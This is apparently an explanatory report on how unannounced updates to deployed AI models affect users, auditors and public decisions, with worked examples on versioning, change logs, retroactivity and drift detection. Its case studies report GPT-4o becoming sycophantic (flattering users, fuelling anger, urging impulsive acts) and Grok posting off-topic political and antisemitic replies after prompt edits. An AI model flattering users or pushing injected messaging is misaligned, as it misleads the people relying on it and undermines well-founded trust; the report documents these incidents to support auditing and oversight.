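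Replicate, a company that runs AI models for developers, identifies each version of a model by its hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall explain that someone who notes the hash when testing a model can later check that Replicate is serving the same version. None of the other services they examined allowed this check.

A hash is much weaker evidence when the service is closed. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers and only reports a hash, the office never receives the file and can't calculate the hash itself. The vendor could report the right hash and run a cheaper model. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed services can't verify which model, numerical precision or hidden prompt the provider used. Even a correctly reported hash, like a snapshot name, covers only the model, not the filters around it. A hash also can't show how much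 a file has changed, because correcting a spelling mistake alters the hash as thoroughly as rewriting a rule.

Researchers are trying to close this gap. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash-based commitment to its model in advance and then faces random audits. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses secure hardware that hashes the model and signs the result. Song's method produces a mathematical proof that the provider ran the promised model, without revealing the model. One such proof, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters (tiny by current standards), took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip. For now, the office would do better to secure a contractual right to inspect the vendor's deployment logs.

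Hashes can also protect the records. In the medical system described in *ClinGuard* (2026), each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone edited Ana's record in April, its hash would no longer match the copy in the next record. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later record too. The office could make that rewriting detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every week. The chain wouldn't expose a record that was false from the start.

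### Why "minor" is hard to define

Software versions often have three numbers, such as 2.4.1. Usually, the first number goes up when an update may break programs that rely on the software, the second when it adds a feature without breaking them, and the third when it fixes a bug. This works fairly well for software because developers can list the commands that must keep working.

There is no such list for behaviour. A programmer could reasonably call the retrained fraud model version 2.4.2, because it accepts the same claims and returns a score in the same format, even though it puts 200 more people a month under investigation.

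Dates avoid the problem because they don't describe the size of a change, but for the same reason they don't show readers which changes deserve attention. An office can use more than one label. The research software deriva-ml, for example, can record a hash, a code reference and a three-part version number for the same workflow. The hash identifies the exact file, and the version number can show how much the change matters.

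The benefits office could raise the first number whenever claimants have to do something new, or whenever a test on last month's 10,000 claims gives a different result for more than 100 people. The retrained model and the model replacement would both be major changes, since each changes the result for 300 people. The prompt edit about payslips affects about 30 people, but it would also be major because they need to send a letter or a payslip. The repair to the handwriting fault would be minor. A change that affected 60 people who all share a first language would fall below the threshold, so the office still needs its separate check on who is affected.

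### What a useful change log entry contains

OpenAI's changelog entry for the November change to its chat-latest alias didn't describe any difference in the model's answers, so a developer would know to run tests but not what to look for.

A change log entry that reported higher average accuracy wouldn't be much better. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compared six commercial AI services, three that tagged images and three that answered questions, before and after updates made between 2020 and 2022. The researchers' software grouped similar cases where the old and new versions differed, and people then checked and named the groups. In the image services, they found 63 groups where an update had made the results significantly worse.

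Google's image tagger became 0.7 percentage points more accurate overall, but its accuracy fell by more than 60 points on stop signs and by 17.7 points on people in black-and-white photos. A newspaper that used it to search its archive would have been worse off after the change. The paper presents all 63 groups as losses hidden by an overall gain, but this can't be true of every group, because the EveryPixel service also became slightly worse on average. The losses in the question-answering services were not statistically significant.

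The paper describes an update by its average improvement, μ, and by σ, which measures how unevenly the update affects different cases. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, σ² is the share of decisions that changed, minus μ². Suppose an update corrects 100 of 1,000 decisions and makes another 100 wrong. Then μ is 0 and σ² is 200/1,000 − 0² = 0.2. A log that gave only the average would show no change, although a fifth of the decisions had flipped.

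Even a breakdown by group will miss some of the unevenness. The groups that Eyuboglu and colleagues found explained only 5% to 17% of it in the image services. The benefits office could ask advice workers which claimants they worry about and test those groups too.

Its entry for the change on 1 March could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Change to claim checks, 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Old rule | We did not usually check a claim only because the person had moved |
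| New rule | If you moved in the past three months and send no proof of address, we will probably check your claim before paying |
| Cases now decided differently | A tenant who moved in January and sends no proof: paid at once before, checked now. A claimant with payslips from two employers: often checked before, usually paid at once now |
| People affected | Among December's 10,000 claims, 250 more people would have faced a check and 50 fewer. Of the 250, 180 had moved recently, and 70 of those were staying with friends or relatives |
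| Reason | The old model missed 22 of the 30 false claims with a recent change of address that we found in 2026. The new one misses 9 |
| Effective date | Claims filed from midnight at the start of 1 March. Earlier claims stay under the old model, including on appeal |
| What stayed the same | Who can get benefits, how much we pay, and how to appeal |
| What we changed after comments | We also accept a signed letter from the person you live with |
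| Versions | Model fraud-risk-2026-06 replaced by fraud-risk-2027-01; prompt unchanged |

The examples are probably the most useful part for claimants, since they can look for a case like their own. An advice charity can use the line about people staying with friends or relatives to decide whom to contact first. The line on what stayed the same will reduce phone calls to the office from people who fear they have lost their benefits. The entry leaves out the cut-off score, which Ana's record includes for the reviewer.

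### Which version applies before, during and after a change

The log entry ties the change to the date of filing because one case can have several dates. Ana moved in January, filed in February and may not get a decision on her appeal until April. If the entry said only "from 1 March", the office and Ana could each pick the date that suited them.

US law generally presumes that a new rule applies only to the future. In 1981 the department in charge of Medicare changed how it calculated hospital wages without taking public comments, and a court struck the change down in 1983. The department then took comments and reissued the same rule in 1984, applied it back to July 1981, and reclaimed more than $2 million from seven hospitals. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the hospitals in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), holding that an agency can't make retroactive rules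 unless Congress has expressly given it that power. According to the law firm Akin Gump, Congress has since allowed retroactive changes to Medicare when a statute makes them necessary or when applying a change only to the future would be against the public interest.

A trial court found that a co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, but the law at the time didn't entitle her to damages. While her appeal was pending, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 created a right to damages for such cases. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't use the new right, because it would attach new consequences to past conduct and Congress hadn't clearly said that it should apply retroactively. The encyclopedia article *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains that legislatures can generally make a law retroactive if they say so clearly. The Court also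 said that new procedures can often apply to cases already in progress.

Both cases concern federal law, so a city would have to check its state's law, but the distinction between standards and procedures is useful anywhere. If the office starts offering appeal hearings by phone in April, Ana should be able to have one, but the stricter standard of 1 March shouldn't apply to her February claim. Someone who also moved in January but files on 2 March does have to send proof. Her move came before the rule took effect, but she files afterward and can still get the document.

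A reviewer who decides an appeal after the change should therefore normally apply the version in force when the person filed the claim. If the new version is more favorable to claimants, the office may apply it to earlier claims, provided it treats all earlier claimants alike. But a reviewer should correct the old model's faults rather than repeat them for consistency. When the model misread handwritten incomes, for example, it was failing to apply the office's rule, so the reviewer should use the correct income.

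Old posts on a platform are harder because they stay visible after the rules change. Suppose a user posts a joke in 2024 and the platform bans jokes of that kind in 2026. Removing the post affects what people see from now on, and it would be odd to ban new jokes of that kind while leaving thousands of old ones up. But adding a strike to the user's account would punish her for something the platform allowed when she did it. A fair approach would be to remove the post without a strike, tell her why, and penalise her only if she posts it again.

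A new classifier makes the question less clear, because the platform can argue, sometimes correctly, that the text always banned the joke and the old classifier missed it. But if the platform left the post up for two years, and especially if a moderator approved it, the user had good reason to think it was allowed. The platform should treat a borderline post like this as if the rule had changed. To do so, it needs to record the date of the post and the versions that applied then, as well as the versions that led to the removal.

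### How long to keep old versions

To apply the old standard to Ana's claim, the reviewer needs a working copy of the old model. Storing it is cheap because a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Running it requires expensive chips, but only for a few minutes per appeal.

The risks are a bigger concern. Old software may have security flaws that nobody repairs any more, and staff could mistakenly send live claims to the old version. The old model may be biased, which could be why the office replaced it. The stored claims contain people's incomes and addresses, which criminals could steal. The office can reduce most of these risks by keeping the old version on a separate system that only appeals staff can use, and by deleting personal data once nobody could still need it for an appeal.

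Many deployers don't have a copy to keep. Reducto, a company that extracts data from documents, lets customers keep using a version for two weeks after a new one replaces it, according to its manual, *Version pinning*. It offers fully frozen versions only to customers that run the software on their own servers or in a private cloud. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4o-transcribe and three other transcription models on 26 February 2027. If the office had used one of them to transcribe a phone interview with Ana on 20 February, nobody could repeat the transcription a week later, so the office would need to have kept the recording. One person interviewed by Eyuboglu and colleagues also doubted that providers could feasibly keep old versions running.

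The law requires organisations to keep less than an appeal may need. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. For benefits systems, this duty also starts in December 2027. The logs have to help people identify substantial modifications, which would be difficult without version labels, but the Act doesn't specify a format. It also doesn't require organisations to keep working copies of old models.

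Six months is too short for a serious dispute. The Arkansas home-care case took more than two years, and hospitals are still arguing about Medicare payments from 2006. The office should keep the record and the old version until the deadline for appeals has passed and it has closed every open case. To save space, it could keep fuller records for riskier decisions, as Solozobov suggests. It might keep full records for the 600 claims it holds in a month and short ones for the 9,400 it pays at once. It would also keep full records for a random sample of the paid claims, so that auditors can compare the two groups.

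If the vendor insists on retiring a model, the office can first run it on a few hundred old claims, with and without proof of address, and save the results. These would show roughly how the model treated people like Ana. They wouldn't settle a close case, which the office should decide in the claimant's favour because it chose a vendor that couldn't preserve the evidence. tairc, in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, similarly advises organisations that test AI to claim only that they saw a certain output on a certain date if they can't identify the version.

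### Ana's appeal

Ana appeals on 12 April. The reviewer opens her record and finds that the new model, fraud-risk-2027-01, scored her claim. The vendor's log shows that an engineer installed it early, at 21:00 on 28 February, so that it would be ready for midnight. The office had promised to use the old model for every claim filed before 1 March, so the reviewer runs Ana's claim five times on the stored copy of fraud-risk-2026-06. The scores fall between 0.50 and 0.54, well below the cut-off of 0.70, so the office could have paid her at once under the old model.

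The office releases her money that day without asking for proof of address. It then checks the other claims filed between 21:00 and midnight. In those three hours, 38 people filed claims and the new model held three of them, including Ana's. The old model would have held only one, so the office also pays a man who hadn't appealed and had no way of knowing what had happened. It adds a dated correction to the change log, noting that the new model started three hours early, and leaves the original entry in place.

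If Ana's record had contained only an alias, such as fraud-risk-latest, the reviewer would have run her claim on the model the alias pointed to in April, which was the new one. That model would have scored her claim at about 0.74 again, and she would probably have lost.

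## What unannounced changes to deployed models have done

The benefits office could work out what had happened to Ana because its vendor had logged the early installation and the office had kept a working copy of the old model. People who use a commercial chatbot usually have neither a log nor an old copy, so they depend on the company to tell them when it changes. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the companies later described the changes in enough detail to compare what happened with what users could have known at the time.

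### Three changes, as the companies described them

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished the next day and published a release note. In the note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in technical subjects and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which would make the model more proactive.

OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also made GPT-4o too eager to please: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

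OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes reward answers that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update generally did well in OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

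By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It announced the withdrawal in a release note on Tuesday 29 April. On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it had expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. OpenAI didn't mention contacting people who had received bad advice that week in either of its two accounts.

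About two weeks later, a change was made to the chatbot Grok's account on X, which answers users' questions in public. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed the account's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about something unrelated, such as business software, might get a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee was responsible.

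The replies stopped within a few hours and somebody deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained itself late on 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) confirms that the company had reversed the edit by then. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't publish the wording of the edit or name the employee.

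In the third case, OpenAI changed how long ChatGPT's reasoning models think before they answer. Users can set this thinking time to a level such as Light, Standard or Extended. Longer thinking delays the answer but can improve it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the Light and Standard levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally reduced Extended too. On 3 February, OpenAI reduced Standard slightly further.

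OpenAI first mentioned these cuts in its release notes on 4 February, the day it restored Extended. The deliberate cuts stayed in place, and the note doesn't give their size. OpenAI had published two other release notes in the meantime, one about GPT-5.2's personality and one about retiring old models. Someone who chose Extended on 15 January for a difficult question about a lease therefore got less thinking than the same setting had provided a week earlier, and couldn't have learned this from the release notes for another 20 days.

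| | GPT-4o | Grok | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Trained behaviour | The prompt | Thinking time, an operating setting |
| Change began | 24 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Company first disclosed a change | 25 April, without mentioning flattery | 15 May | 4 February |
| Company explained the problem | 29 April to 2 May | 15 May | 4 February |
| What the company corrected | It restored the old version | It reversed the edit and began publishing prompts | It restored Extended but kept the other cuts |
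| Was it silent? | Announced, but poorly described | Yes, for about two days | Yes, for 25 days |

The April 2025 GPT-4o update is a borderline case under Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, because OpenAI announced the update but not that it made the model more flattering. OpenAI hadn't tested for flattery, and a longer release note would have helped only if it had. In August 2024, OpenAI had already begun a release note with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it was still researching how to measure and describe changes in a model's behaviour.

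The thinking-time cuts would have been much easier to announce. OpenAI knew on 10 January that it was reducing two of the levels and could have said so in one sentence. It didn't know that it had also changed Extended by accident, but a user who had read that Standard was now faster might have checked Extended too.

A duty to give notice wouldn't have prevented the Grok edit, since an employee who avoids review is unlikely to write a change log entry. Publishing prompts helps only if the published copy always matches the one in use. On 7 July 2025, less than two months after xAI's promises, another change led Grok to post antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that it had updated code affecting the bot. xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically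 correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line didn't appear in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and suggested that it automate the updates.

Even so, xAI disclosed more than some of its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI's repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X by November 2025, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclosed no system prompts for their leading models.

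In May 2025, after its own incident, OpenAI also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. On 6 June it reported that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had found more content that needed attention. The release notes have no entry for the original deployment. Counting the unannounced cuts of January 2026, OpenAI had at least two lapses in nine months, so people who have to rely on a model need more than a company's promise to announce changes.

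### What nine AI companies disclose

These incidents became public because people noticed them or the company described them. Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to find out what providers disclose routinely. It has 29 questions about a provider's public documents and its service for developers, including whether a customer can stay on an exact model version and how much warning the provider gives before retiring one. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

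The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. The results for individual questions are more informative:

| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can stay on | 5 of 9 |
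| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders match a response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Providers generally test their models for safety and publish a good deal about the tests, but it is hard to connect a published result to the model that answers a particular request. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers use snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. If an insurer's customer were harmed by a dangerous answer, her lawyer couldn't tell from public documents whether the safety results applied to the model that gave it.

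Anthropic came closest to showing that its published test results apply to the model it deployed. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, and developers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that the service runs the named snapshot with the same prompt and filters as in the tests.

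The zero for content policies is less worrying, because it would be confusing if a user could ask one model for something and lose her account for asking another model for the same thing.

The same model can also differ from one service to another. By default, Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can affect its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model, but the other six hosts in the study don't, so a company that moves an open model from one host to another could get different results without knowing why.

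One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. The published paper is also inconsistent about C2, the question of whether a changelog describes changes in the behaviour of existing models. The count is four of nine providers in the text but three in the code beside it. Both are fewer than half, but the error affects the question that matters most for silent updates. Small differences in the ranking don't mean much. OpenAI leads on points, but Cohere leads on percentage because two of the questions don't apply to Cohere.

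The scorecard also measures only what providers disclose, so a company's score doesn't show how often it changes its models. To find out whether models change, someone has to ask them the same questions again later.

### An audit repeated after a year

In an early and well-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2024), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023. They found that the models' handling of mathematics, sensitive questions and code differed greatly between the two dates. OpenAI hadn't disclosed when or how it updated the models. Those models are long out of date, and the study compared only two dates, three months apart.

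In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked whether the results of a bias audit still hold after a year. Facchini gave language models a startup pitch and a short profile of its founder, and asked whether they would invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested men and women of six origins, and the universities were either famous (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run submitted 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 requests. The study made 248,400 requests in all, with runs in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

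The September 2025 test covered four models. A year later, Facchini could repeat it on only one of them under the same name, the OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Providers had retired two of the others, and Together AI had withdrawn the fourth from the service Facchini used.

The snapshot's pattern of bias had changed, even though the prompts were identical to the last character. In 2025 it offered founders from famous universities €16,950 more on average than the others, and in 2026 €12,966 more. Facchini also gives such gaps as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts:

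d = (average for one group − average for the other) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of about €36,000, the first gap has an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.47 and the second 0.37. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The advantage for founders with French names over white Americans fell from 0.30 to zero.

The evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. Facchini tested nine effects together and found a difference between the two years that would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But the 5,400 requests in a run use only 36 names, so they give much less information about names than 5,400 different founders would. After Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine effects, no single change was statistically significant. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the old results no longer described the model, but not that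 it had stopped favouring French names.

It is also unclear what OpenAI changed, if anything. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Facchini's records from 2025 don't include the model name that the service returned with each answer, so Facchini claims only that requests to the same model name returned different results. That is still a problem for someone who relied on the earlier results.

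Replacing a model can reduce a bias in one decision and increase it in another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from famous universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a great improvement.

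Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before retiring a generally available model with what happened to models in the study:

| Company | Notice promised | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
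| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the retirement notice they had promised, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google had promised none but gave slightly more than either. The promises are in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of their contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. The promised periods apply only to retirement, so a company can change a model's filters or default settings under the same name with no minimum notice.

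Model changes are awkward for laws that treat an audit as valid for a fixed time. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and each audit counts for up to a year. If an employer's tool ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and passed an audit on 14 September 2025, the audit would still have had three and a half months left when Google shut the model down on 1 June 2026. An audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026 would have gone out of date even faster, because on 8 October Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the switch in its changelog, but the old name kept working. In Facchini's tests, the advantage for founders from famous universities was 0.41 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

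An employer could still use last year's audit as a warning about what to look for, because all 16 runs with the original pitch favoured founders from famous universities, whichever company made the model. The employer shouldn't quote the audit's numbers, though. Facchini recommends testing several models for the same bias, repeating an audit whenever a provider announces a change, and requiring providers to identify the model version in every response. Repeating audits only after announcements would miss unannounced changes, so an employer would also need a small test to run every week or so.

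The study covers one task, and Facchini chose the main hypotheses about change over time after seeing the first two rounds of data. Other researchers would need to repeat it with hiring or benefits decisions to learn how quickly audits usually go out of date. Facchini claims only that the size of the preference for graduates of famous universities changed, not that the preference is unfair.

### Whether users notice

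If people could tell when a model had changed, they could at least check its answers more carefully. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied this with facial recognition software that helps people identify unknown faces in historical photographs. They first ran an online experiment to test whether users could detect a change in the underlying model. In a second study, people kept diaries while using an updated system for real work.

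Users had difficulty noticing the updates, but the updates still affected their behavior and performance. Users also developed conflicting folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works. For example, if a familiar photograph suddenly produced different matches, one user might decide that the software had learned from her earlier searches and trust the new matches too much, while another might blame a poor scan and rescan the photograph unnecessarily.

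Complaints are a poor way to find silent updates, because people who don't notice a change won't complain, and those who notice one may report the wrong cause. The Grok edit was a rare exception because Grok's replies were public and obviously out of place.

Announcing a change may not help people understand it. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even an expert can't work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and the diagnostic system gives different diagnoses. Even if she knows when the update happened, she may not know which diagnosis to believe. The newer version is probably better on average, but it could be worse for patients like hers.

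Hatherley explains that people who work with a system learn when to rely on it and when to overrule it. An update can make this knowledge outdated. Hatherley cites 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that the combined performance of people and an AI system fell sharply after an update, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. Hatherley expects the recovery to take longer if people don't understand what changed. That seems likely, and it would take longer still if they didn't know the system had changed.

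One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues. Hatherley answers that colleagues can ask an expert what changed, whereas a tiny update may make a model respond very differently for reasons nobody can discover. Language models can generate explanations of their answers, but an explanation from the new version is poor evidence of why the old version answered differently.

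Hatherley considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. An "update card" could list changes in accuracy, training data and known biases, but few people would keep up if the system changed every other day. Software could compare the two versions' reasoning on similar cases, but its explanations would be approximations and might make users too confident. Developers could also choose updates that preserve what the old version got right. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score:

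C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the benefits office's old model judged 9,000 of 10,000 test claims correctly and a new one judges 9,200 correctly, including 8,700 of the 9,000 that the old one got right. Then C is 8,700/9,000, or about 0.97. The new model is better overall but makes 300 mistakes that the old one didn't. A caseworker who had learned to trust the old model on those claims would have no reason to double-check them.

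*Update Opacity*, the article that proposed thresholds for telling users about changes, distinguishes information about updates that doesn't exist in a usable form, information that exists but that users can't get in time, and information that they receive but can't use. OpenAI's flattering update mostly belongs in the first category, because OpenAI had no measurement of flattery to publish. The deliberate thinking-time cuts fit the second, since OpenAI knew about them for weeks before users did. An example of the third is a clinician who has a full technical report but can't use it while treating an emergency patient.

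### Losing trust and losing good reasons for trust

A silent update can do harm without affecting people's trust in a system. People can trust a system for good or bad reasons, but their reliance on it is well founded when they have good evidence that it will do what they need. A silent update can take that evidence away.

That is probably what happened to many people who used the Extended setting in January 2026. They had chosen it because they wanted more careful answers, and perhaps had found it reliable in December. After 10 January the setting was different, so their earlier experience no longer applied, but they knew of no reason to trust it less. With GPT-4o, trust may even have grown as the reasons for it got weaker, because the people who tried the update before its release liked it.

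Trust can also fall when nothing is wrong with the system. Hatherley mentions that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment in healthcare kept changing without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. Some of those changes may have been correct. An AI company that announces every small improvement without explaining it could have the same effect on its users.

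A company that cares mainly about trust might therefore keep quiet about a change, particularly if it expects nobody to notice. This would be a mistake even if it worked, because users would keep relying on the system when they shouldn't. When OpenAI disclosed the thinking-time cuts, some users may well have trusted it less. But they could also repeat any important questions they had asked since 10 January, which they couldn't have known to do before.

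Loss of trust and loss of well-founded reliance also affect different people. A ChatGPT user who feels deceived can switch to another chatbot. A claimant whose payment depends on a caseworker who relies on an updated model may have no opinion about the model, or may not know it exists, and still have to wait two months for her money.

### Evidence that some unannounced changes do no harm

Many silent updates probably make no difference to anyone, and a few do some good. Late on that Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt without waiting to announce it, and the edit reduced the flattery users got. The thinking-time cuts may have suited most people who used Light or Standard, if OpenAI was right that they preferred faster responses.

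Facchini tested six models in September 2026 and repeated the test five weeks later. Three of them, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, showed no detectable change after correction for multiple tests. Of the others, Google had replaced one, a newer OpenAI model gave uncertain results, and Claude Fable 5.1's preference for famous universities clearly increased, from 0.71 to 0.88. Each test was repeated only once, so even that increase could be ordinary variation between runs.

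The three stable results are also limited, because Facchini couldn't see whether the providers had updated those models. There may have been no silent update, rather than one that did no harm. The year-long comparison of gpt-4.1 is a little more helpful because the model's overall pattern did change. Even so, Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.2 in five of the nine effects, including the preferences for women and for famous universities. The old audit would therefore still have been roughly right about how the model treated women.

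Facchini also cites Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases that affect managers' decisions and found its responses largely consistent between an early and a late version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same model had changed a great deal on mathematics and code, so whether an update is harmless can depend on what someone uses the model for.

A company can't foresee every use of a model it updates, and it sometimes misjudges how an update will affect even ordinary uses, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle. A company's belief that a change is harmless is therefore a poor reason to leave the change out of a public log.

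## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Suppose the vendor had installed the new fraud model without telling the benefits office. The office could still have found out by submitting old claims again and comparing the results. An auditor or journalist can do much the same with any system that accepts test cases, such as a chatbot or a model that developers pay to use. The routine has five steps:

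1. Save dated copies of the published rules and the provider's changelog.
2. Choose a fixed set of test cases, and store the exact inputs and settings.
3. Run the set several times at the start, to measure how often the system disagrees with itself.
4. Run it again on a schedule, with the same inputs and settings.
5. Test whether the results from different dates differ by more than the system's usual disagreement with itself.

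### The drift statistic and ordinary randomness

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple drift statistic, which is the probability that two consecutive versions of a system give different outcomes on the same case:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

The vendor's update changes the outcome of 300 claims in 10,000 (250 new flags and 50 dropped), so D is 3%. The model replacement described earlier also has a D of 3%, even though it leaves the monthly total unchanged.

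Abbas and colleagues point out that drift isn't a failure in itself, since the new outcomes may be better. The statistic also misses changes within one kind of outcome. If the model flagged the same people but started giving them different reasons, D would be zero.

D is rarely zero even when nobody has changed anything, because language models answer partly at random. Answers can still vary with that randomness set to its minimum, because the provider's computers process many people's requests together and may send the same request to different chips. If a system flags a claim with probability p, two runs of the same version disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a claim so close to the cut-off that the model flags it half the time, and about 2% for a claim it flags 1% of the time.

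Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the well-known 2023 study of ChatGPT included this check and found that two runs of the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If two runs of the same version of the benefits system differed on 3% of claims, a D of 3% between February and March would be no evidence of a change. If they differed on only 0.5%, the office would expect about 10 different outcomes among 2,000 claims, and the 60 implied by a D of 3% would be very strong evidence of a change.

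Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model could differ by up to about 3 percentage points from one server to another. The office should spread its first runs over several days, because one afternoon is too short to measure this variation.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so an office that tested every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that factories have long used to monitor production. The monitor updates a running score as results come in and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. An office without a statistician could respond to any surprising result by repeating the test on fresh claims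 before accusing the vendor.

### How many claims the office needs

Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flagged share from 4% to 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tests each version on different claims, it needs this many for each:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.960 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.06:

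n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

With 1,860 claims per version, the old version would flag about 74 (4%) and the new one about 112 (6%). Even then, the office would miss the change one time in five. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% equally reliably would take about 6,740 claims per version.

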